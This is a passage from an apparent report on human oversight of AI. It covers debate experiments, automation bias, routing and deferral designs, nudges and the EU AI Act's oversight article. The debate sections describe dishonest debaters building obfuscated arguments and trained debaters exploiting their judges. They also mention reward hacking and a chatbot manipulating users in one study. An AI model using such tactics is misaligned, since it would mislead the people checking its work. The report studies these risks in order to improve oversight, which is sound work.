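4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
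5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer without holding a debate.

In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose, not every argument about both places.

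The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an agent's best strategy is to be honest, because its opponent will expose any falsehood. Irving and colleagues state this assumption and say that only experiments can show whether it holds for human judges.

A question about prime numbers shows why the assumption is plausible. Suppose one agent states how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers, and how many are in each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent points to that half, the first agent splits it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime.

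Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A judge that is a fast algorithm can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a single agent's answer. The same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by deciding a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

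"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits without a debate, and 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels. But unlike language models, which can invent facts, these agents could not lie about what a pixel looked like.

### The usual comparison

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. They assign the answer at random, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right only half of the time.

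Comparing a format with ordinary consultancy is a reasonable test if the judge has no idea whether the AI is honest. But an ordinary chatbot argues for the answer it would have given anyway, a setup researchers call open consultancy. If that answer is right 75% of the time, so is a judge who always agrees with it. A format can therefore easily beat ordinary consultancy and still do worse than always accepting the chatbot's answer.

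### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, compared human judges with the policy of accepting every answer. They gave each of 192 people four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants gave their own answer and a probability, questioned a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and could then revise both. They knew the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. For each participant, the chatbot's answer was right on exactly three of the four questions.

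Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot, but they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. The published figures imply that they rejected about 38% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. They were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and would have needed to be more than three times as likely to do better than accepting every answer.

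Before the conversation, half of the participants also read arguments written by the AI for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong, but they were less easily persuaded in general. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about three on average, compared with about five in the other group. This made their stated probabilities less accurate overall, because most of the answers they doubted were right.

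In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Catching contradictions will work less well on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at lying.

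### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

The participants in that study could not look anything up. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, whose answers were again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%.

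The freelancers' research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

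Careful research should, on average, lower confidence in a wrong answer, so something went wrong when the freelancers became more confident in the AI's wrong answers. But confirmation bias may not be the only cause. The AI may have learned some of its mistakes from the same misleading web pages that the freelancers found. The research also helped the freelancers somewhat in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, since they gained less confidence in the wrong ones.

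Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the freelancers, but their scores varied far more. Two got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers, and two got 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have pulled the freelancers' scores toward the AI's score of 75%, though ten people are too few to be sure.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of fact, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people succeeded mainly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. If so, the advantage will shrink as models learn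 the facts that people know. The reanalysis can't prove this explanation, because people may have talked longer about harder questions.

Recchia's own studies used models from 2023. A newer model would get more of these questions right, which would make accepting every answer harder to beat. It could also argue better for both sides, so the studies may underestimate how much opposing arguments can help.

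### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people who already held strong opinions. They chose 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In others, one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer.

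Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both the mainstream and sceptical groups. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56% but raised the sceptical group's from 59% to 64%, and for the sceptics the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. Judges' stated probabilities were also more accurate after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy and the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50%.

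Consultancy did badly largely because the consultant was wrong so often. By the published counts, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more than after a debate. Accepting all of that consultant's answers would make them right 75% of the time. Rahman and colleagues show that debate protects people from an AI that is as likely to mislead them as to inform them, but not that it helps people supervise an AI that is usually right.

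### When half the judges start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test with newer debaters and less familiar subjects. They asked 507 people about ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for research into them.

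In the basic debate experiment, 92 people read a debate about the specific claims between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then answered again. Another 80 questioned a single copy that argued for one claim.

| Format | General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Debate | Right | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
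| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 38% | 34% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51% | 49% |

After debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57% to 73%.

The researchers aimed for about half of the participants in every experiment to start with the wrong general belief, so that each experiment could show both whether debate corrects mistakes and whether it misleads people who are right.

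The overall percentages therefore depend on how many judges started with the right belief, and they do not describe the public. If 90% of the judges had started with the right belief and each group had responded as in the table, accuracy would have risen from 58% to 68%, a gain of ten points instead of 16. If only 10% had, it would have risen from 24% to 47%.

The low starting point also makes the gain look more impressive than the final accuracy of 57.6%. Choosing at random after the debate would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. If all 92 people had guessed, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 57.6% of them being right. Still, guessing does not explain why people who started with the right belief also improved, although neither group's gain was statistically significant on its own.

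Carro and colleagues then tested whether several judges did better than one. They sorted the answers of 216 people into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a gain of only two groups each time, so there is little evidence that the weighting helped. A majority vote can amplify errors when most people are wrong, as with the cancerous cells, so voting is safer after a debate has corrected some of those errors.

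Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not help. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Arguments too long to refute

In the prime number example, the opponent always knows which half of the count is false. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in a long argument for it. If the argument has 100 steps and each looks sound, the honest debater can only insist that one of them is wrong, and few judges will find that convincing.

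OpenAI researchers encountered this problem soon after the original proposal. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their 2019 work on how people can get correct answers from experts in unfamiliar subjects. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the OpenAI researchers found that dishonest debaters could build long, complicated arguments that honest ones could not rebut simply, which the researchers named obfuscated arguments.

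*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a theoretical solution. One debater breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the other estimates how probable each claim is. The second debater can therefore express doubt about an argument without identifying the faulty step. None of the experiments with people described here used this design.

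A more modest reply is that judges do not have to settle every debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports experiments in which judges gave probabilities, so they could stay near 50% when a debate confused them. Debate could still be useful for other questions if judges recognise when they are confused. But in Rahman's experiment, judges were overconfident after debates, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

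### Debaters that exploit their judges

People make predictable mistakes, and an AI rewarded for winning debates may learn to exploit them, which researchers call judge hacking. For example, readers trust longer explanations more, even though length doesn't indicate accuracy. If such mistakes favour the false side often enough, lying becomes easier than refuting a lie, and the training rewards dishonesty.

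The experiments by Rahman and Carro provide little evidence about this danger, because the researchers only instructed the debaters to argue but did not train them to win. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that trained debaters. In one, training with a weaker AI as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended.

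A jury might help, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on another, but not if all the jurors have the same weakness. Carro and colleagues tested this with juries of AI models that read a debate and then discussed it. On juries of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. On juries of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be due to chance.

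On juries of identical models, jurors in a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than jurors in a mistaken minority. On mixed juries, the reverse was true. The researchers had built the mixed juries from several companies' models and had also given the jurors different personal backgrounds, so either difference could explain the improvement. Nobody has yet shown that a more varied jury of people is harder to exploit.

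### Questions with only two answers

In the experiments with assigned sides, one debater always defends the truth. In real oversight, both answers may be wrong, or the question may be whether a long plan contains any serious flaw. Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this by letting the agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, and show the judge small parts of a document too long to read. That could help a judge decide whether a flaw reported by one agent is real, but not find a flaw that neither agent knows about. Carro and colleagues accept that their questions were hard because people lacked the facts, not because the answers took many steps of reasoning.

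Giving both sides equal space can also make people forget the base rate. Suppose a judge picks the true side in 70% of debates, whichever side is true. The verdict has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or 2.3. If a flagged benefit request has a 15% chance of being fraudulent before the debate, a verdict of fraud raises that to only 29%. An officer who read "70% accurate" and refused the claimant would repeat the mistake people make with the taxicab witness. Likewise, if the judge decides against a model that is right more often than the judge is, the officer should normally investigate further before overruling the model.

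### AI models as judges

Debates take time to read, so developers would like AI models to judge most of them. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, judging debates without special instructions, was about as accurate as the human judges (69.8%, compared with 70.1%). When the researchers gave it the human participants' personal details and beliefs, and shared the same information with the debaters, its accuracy rose to 78.5%.

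Carro and colleagues got mixed results with a wider range of models. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they could learn less from a debate than people did, but they could still be confused by it.

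When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the wrong general belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while the accuracy of people who really held that belief rose from 20% to 44%. This is not a fair comparison of open-mindedness, because the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the assigned point of view, although it was also told to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

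AI models also have trouble judging AI safety research, a task developers may want to give them if AI systems take over much of that research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and whose scorers were strongly confident.

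The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the higher-scoring proposal in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the scores 77% of the time. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing, and the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 did better when the two proposals addressed different research questions, choosing the higher-scoring one in 69% of 74 pairs. The scores reflect what researchers preferred, not which projects would have succeeded, so a model that chose the lower-scoring proposal may sometimes have been right.

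## Ways of dividing the work between person and machine

An officer who sees a machine's answer has to decide how far to trust it, and people often do this badly. An office can change the task instead of trying to change how the officer judges. It can ask for the officer's opinion before showing the model's, combine the two opinions with a formula, assign each request to either the officer or the model, or let the model rule out some of the options. Each arrangement spares the officer a judgement that people find hard, but leaves other errors in place.

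### Answering first

An officer who has already recorded an opinion is less likely to adopt the model's answer without thinking. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that interrupt quick acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

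Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people who had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographed meals. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

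When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they used a forcing design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that having people answer first works better than a short delay.

Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, while copying the AI every time would have scored 75%. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their accuracy from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of those same questions right, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from bad advice. Because overall accuracy barely changed, forcing must also have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, by about five points on these averages.

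Later results are mixed. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall problem, which is about switching doors in a game show. People without a chatbot got 33% right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who could first try each puzzle alone got 67%. That last group also saw each puzzle twice, and it consulted ChatGPT about twice as often. The more frequent consultation probably explains much of the gain. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment could not test whether answering first helps people catch errors.

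In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw it immediately. The AI's explanation included why their own answer was worse, which the researchers suspect made it more persuasive. Answering first did not help doctors who classified heart sounds either.

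*Who Should I Trust* (2023) proposes using forcing only when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. That would avoid making people doubt good advice, but the office would need to estimate who is more likely to be right in each case. It could also use those estimates to combine the two opinions or to decide who handles the case.

### Combining two opinions with a formula

If officers answer first, the office has a record of what they thought before the model influenced them. A formula can then combine their answers with the model's output, so officers never have to weigh that output themselves.

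Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and a weight on each term allows for shared evidence and overconfidence:

log combined odds = log prior odds + *u* × log(officer's likelihood ratio) + *v* × log(model's likelihood ratio)

Each likelihood ratio is the officer's or the model's odds divided by the prior odds. The rule resembles Grether's, except that the office chooses the weights.

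For example, take a base rate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The officer and the model each put the probability of fraud at 30%, or about 8 to 19, so each has a likelihood ratio of 8. The right combination depends on how much of their evidence is the same:

| Shared evidence | Weights *u* and *v* | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 64 | 77% |
| Half | 2/3 | 16 | 46% |
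| All | 1/2 | 8 | 30% |

If half of the evidence is shared but the office treats it as separate, the office will get a figure of 77% and refuse this request, because that is above the earlier 75% threshold. The correct figure is 46%, which only justifies a check.

These weights come from the formula 1 / (1 + *ρ*), which applies when the officer and the model are equally accurate and the strength of their evidence follows a bell curve. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely their log likelihood ratios move together among fraudulent requests alone or honest requests alone. With half of the evidence shared, *ρ* is 0.5 and each weight is two-thirds. This is lower than the three-quarters that would result from subtracting the shared half once, because when both estimates of fraud are this high, the shared facts probably account for more than half of the suspicion.

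An office would estimate the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For each past request, it needs the officer's probability before seeing the score, the model's probability, and whether the request was fraudulent. If officers are overconfident, the regression gives their opinions less weight. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per weight. For two weights, that means 20 frauds, or about 400 randomly chosen and investigated requests at a base rate of 5%. Separate weights for each of 50 officers would require about 20,000 requests.

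If an officer gives only a verdict, the office needs to know how often that officer gives each verdict for fraudulent requests and for honest ones. A table of these rates is called a confusion matrix. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use such tables to decide whose answers to count when several people label an image. In simulations with real people's recorded answers, this worked better than choosing people at random. But the method assumes that people's answers are independent, so it can count shared evidence twice.

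### Learning to defer

An officer using a formula must still read every file. A family of algorithms called learning to defer trains a model to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. The algorithms learn from the facts of past cases, the right answers and the person's answers. They produce a predictor, which gives answers, and a selector, which chooses whether the model or the person decides each case.

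*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) sets out the loss that training tries to minimise:

- If the model decides, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
- If the person decides, the loss is *δ* for the person's time, plus *α* if the person is wrong.

If the office knew the chance of each error, the best policy would be:

pass the case to the person when P(model wrong) > *α* × P(person wrong) + *δ*

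Suppose *α* is 1 and *δ* is 0.05. If the model is wrong about 20% of requests from self-employed claimants and officers are wrong about 12%, the officers should decide, because 20% is more than 17% (12% + 5%). If the model is wrong about 30% of requests from students and officers are wrong about 28%, the model should decide, because 30% is less than 33% (28% + 5%). The model therefore keeps the students' requests, even though it makes more errors on them. An office that passed on every case with low model confidence would waste its officers' time on these requests.

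Computers cannot minimise this loss directly, because it jumps from one value to another as the model changes. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the smoother functions, called surrogate losses, that developers minimise instead. With a good surrogate, a model that nearly minimises the surrogate is guaranteed to nearly minimise the real loss too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) studies algorithms that choose both which expert gets a case and what advice the expert sees. It proves that one natural surrogate lacks this guarantee, so a model can nearly minimise it in training and still send cases to the worse expert.

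The office also has to know how often officers are wrong about each kind of request, including requests the model would normally decide. *To Ask or Not to Ask* treats the expert as fixed, but officers may work differently once they receive only the cases the model passes to them. For example, fraud may be more common or less common in those cases than in all requests, and officers who still use the old base rate will misjudge them.

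### Choosing what to show and what to delegate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measures how people respond to an AI and uses the results to design the division of work. The method is based on a curve, V(*x*), which gives the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that the answer is "true". The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. It should decide alone where V(*x*) is below that figure, and the person should decide where V(*x*) is above it.

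To estimate the curve, the researchers asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o for each, and could search the web. Three points on the curve show how the method works:

| AI's probability of "true" | Accuracy of copying the AI | People's accuracy | Who should decide |
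|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The AI should decide alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%. The researchers predicted that this policy would be right 75.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone, 67.3% for people alone and 73.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for every statement. They then tested five policies on new participants, and every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

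Most of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. If people did not see the AI's figure on the statements they received, predicted accuracy fell only to 74.8%. A statistical rule that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's did about as well as the best routing policy, so asking people for their own estimates added almost nothing. Asking them could also backfire in practice, because people may exaggerate their estimates if they know a formula will combine them with the AI's.

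People did worse than the AI on its confident predictions mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The radiologists' main error, by contrast, was giving the AI too little weight. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its prediction was 50%, but this did little harm.

The curve can also show whether to hide some of the AI's figures, which might help if seeing them made people stop checking. In this experiment, predicted accuracy was highest with exact figures, at 73.5%, but a simple three-level signal, like a traffic light, came close at 73.2%.

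The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption can fail when the person and the AI use mostly the same evidence. In this study, the correlation between their assessments was low (0.13 to 0.20 after controlling for whether the statement was true). It might be much higher for officers who read the same file as the model, so an office should test the predictions before relying on them.

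In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy still sent a substantial share of the statements to people, though far fewer than before. But it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Separate roles in radiology

A hospital can divide the work by stage as well as by case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research. They argue that radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and propose three arrangements:

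- AI first: the AI prepares the patient's history from the records, then the radiologist interprets the scan.
- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the scan, then the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- Case allocation: the AI handles some cases, the radiologist handles others, and they share the rest.

A hospital could switch between them, for example using AI first for chest X-rays overnight and doctor first when teaching trainees.

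If the AI only prepares the patient's history or drafts the report, the radiologist doesn't have to combine two opinions about the same scan. That removes the double counting found in the radiology experiment, though a history that omits an important fact can still mislead them.

Case allocation can also make abnormal scans more common among those the radiologist reads. For example, given 1,000 scans, 50 of them abnormal, an AI might clear 800 as normal, including two abnormal ones by mistake, and pass on the other 200. Abnormal scans would then make up 24% of the radiologist's cases instead of 5%, which should weaken the prevalence effect. But nobody will see the two missed cases unless the hospital rereads some of the cleared scans. If it rereads a random tenth, it has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of them, so the hospital would need to keep checking for a long time to learn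 the AI's miss rate.

Rajpurkar and Topol have not tested these arrangements together. They call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and what happens to patients.

### Letting the machine narrow the options

A machine can also remove the worst options and let a person choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people who each played ten rounds of a wildfire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, while the fire could spread from the others.

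An AI trained on the game gave every burning tile a score, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Players could choose only tiles whose score was within a margin, *ε*, of the best. The system also added a little randomness. Players could choose any burning tile when *ε* was 1, but almost always had to take the AI's first choice when it was 0.

Players did best with a margin of about 0.1. Measured by how many tiles caught fire, they did 29.65% better than people playing without restrictions and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The researchers reported the best of dozens of margins, which may slightly overstate the gain over the AI. Still, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, a result called complementarity that most pairs of people and machines fail to achieve.

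The design works without requiring players to decide when to trust the AI. It prevents players who overrate their own judgement from picking a tile that the AI rates as terrible, and still makes players who trust the AI too much choose when several tiles remain. The researchers decide how much freedom to allow by measuring results at different margins. The extremes amount to the AI alone and the person alone, so the best margin should do at least as well as either, provided there is enough data to find it.

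Straitouri and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding that margin. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, tests the midpoint of each, discards the intervals whose midpoints do clearly worse, and splits the rest in half. This is easy in a game that produces a score within minutes, but an office that learns the outcomes of its decisions years later could not search this way.

The result comes from one simple game in which the same margin applied throughout. A person cannot choose a good option that the machine has removed, even if they have decisive information that the machine lacks. For an officer who can only pay or refuse, narrowing the options amounts to routing the case. If one option remains, the model has decided, and if both remain, the officer decides alone.

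### Training, warnings and nudges

When an officer must still weigh the model's advice, the office can try to improve the officer's judgement through training. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two short computer courses on Bayesian reasoning. People who learned to turn percentages into counts improved more than people who learned to put numbers into Bayes' rule, and they kept more of that improvement weeks later. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that a course of less than an hour improved people's forecasts of world events by 6% to 11%, measured by the Brier score. Neither study tested whether training made people better at supervising a machine.

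In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Alex Moehring said it is hard to teach people to combine several pieces of evidence. He suggested instead training AI tools to look for what people miss, which Amin and colleagues also recommend.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored 73%, while those whose advice was correct scored 85%. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

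Warnings about AI error have had uneven effects. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people judge whether images of tissue contained more dark or light cells. In the first experiment, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them follow less of its bad advice, but telling them that it was right 80% of the time did not, although the two statements mean the same thing.

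In the third experiment, with 243 people, a general warning hardly helped while the AI was on. On the images that the AI always got wrong, people made errors 32% of the time with a warning and 35% without one, compared with 4% for people who had no AI. Most of those with the AI said afterwards that they had noticed it making mistakes, so knowing that a machine is fallible is not enough to make people reject its wrong answers.

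A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained serious errors, planted for the trial. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for its advice on each case. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

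Physicians given these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested the nudges only together, so we can't tell which part helped. The traffic light probably mattered more, because it gave physicians new evidence about which advice was wrong, while the accuracy figure was the same for every case. The traffic light's value depends on the three models not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes. The models may catch planted errors more easily than the natural mistakes that language models share.

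Making people reply to a warning does not seem to make it more effective. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, while a chatbot tried to manipulate them. They followed its recommendations 72% of the time with no warning, 54% with warnings they could dismiss, and 63% when they had to write a reply to each warning. The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance.

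Unlike balanced feedback and planted errors, which give supervisors practice at finding mistakes, most of these warnings only tell people that mistakes exist.

### The designs compared

| Design | Error it addresses | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person answers first | Copying the machine | Buçinca and colleagues found less copying of wrong advice but no overall gain | The person can often find the answer alone |
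| Formula combines both | Wrong weights and double counting | More accurate than most radiologists; about equal to routing in fact-checking | Independent first opinions and known outcomes |
| Routing | Poor judgement about when to overrule | Agarwal and colleagues predicted 75.1% accuracy, against 73.3% for the AI alone | A calibrated machine, and data on people's accuracy for each kind of case |
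| Machine narrows options | Poor judgement about when to trust | Straitouri and colleagues found a 2.31% gain over the AI alone | More than two options, and quick feedback to set the margin |
| Training and nudges | Faulty reasoning and unnoticed errors | Qazi and colleagues found a gain of 7.6 points | A signal that distinguishes bad advice from good |

On this evidence, an office with good records should try routing before it asks officers to weigh the model's advice on every request. An office without them could start by having officers answer first, which would at least begin to build those records.

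### Stable data, skill and responsibility

Formulas and routing depend on the future resembling the past. If the developer retrains the model to use bank records that officers already check, the model's assessments will overlap more with the officers', and a formula that keeps last year's weights will count the bank records twice. If fraudsters change their methods, the model may approve, with high confidence, fraudulent requests that no officer will see.

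An officer's sense of when to trust a model also comes from past cases, usually fewer of them and with less feedback. A formula is easier to update. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate the AI as the cases slowly change. When they replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, they could estimate the new division of work without repeating the experiment on people. Sudden changes are harder to handle, so the office needs a random sample of investigated requests and a rule for returning work to officers when errors rise.

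People may also lose skills they no longer practise. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that, after Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths called adenomas in 22% of patients, down from 28%. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made its characteristic error 24% of the time after it was switched off, compared with 6% for people who had never used it.

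In both studies, people saw a machine's output while they worked. Routing could do less damage, because officers decide the requests sent to them on their own, but they would lose practice on the kinds handled by the model. The office can send them a random 5% of those requests without the model's result. Out of 10,000 such requests, officers would get 500 to practise on, and if the office investigates those 500, it would also have data to update the routing.

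Responsibility is harder to preserve. An officer whose estimate goes into a formula can truthfully tell a claimant that somebody else set the rule that led to the refusal. Defenders of formulas can reply that the managers who chose the weights are responsible and can explain their choice openly. An officer who signs whatever the model recommends is only formally responsible. In the fact-checking experiment, keeping a person in charge of every decision would also have lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.5%, or 16 more mistakes in every 1,000 statements, which some organisations may accept in order to keep a person in charge.

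But a manager who can defend the weights may know nothing about a particular claimant. If the claimant has a good explanation that neither the model nor the formula took into account, somebody must have the authority and the time to reopen the case.

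## Laws and institutions that require human oversight

Some laws require organisations to have a person check a machine's decisions, or to let people request a check. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that machines make alone. The AI Act of 2024 goes further by describing what a supervisor must be able to do. Both laws rely on people to make judgements that they often get wrong.

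### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include systems that score exams, sort job applications or rate people's credit. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things supervisors must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column shows why each is difficult.

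| Clause | What the supervisor must be able to do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Only six of 48 medically trained people mentioned that a failing AI had become less reliable |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A general warning hardly reduced people's errors |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Doctors and students often said 95% when a positive test meant a 2% chance of disease |
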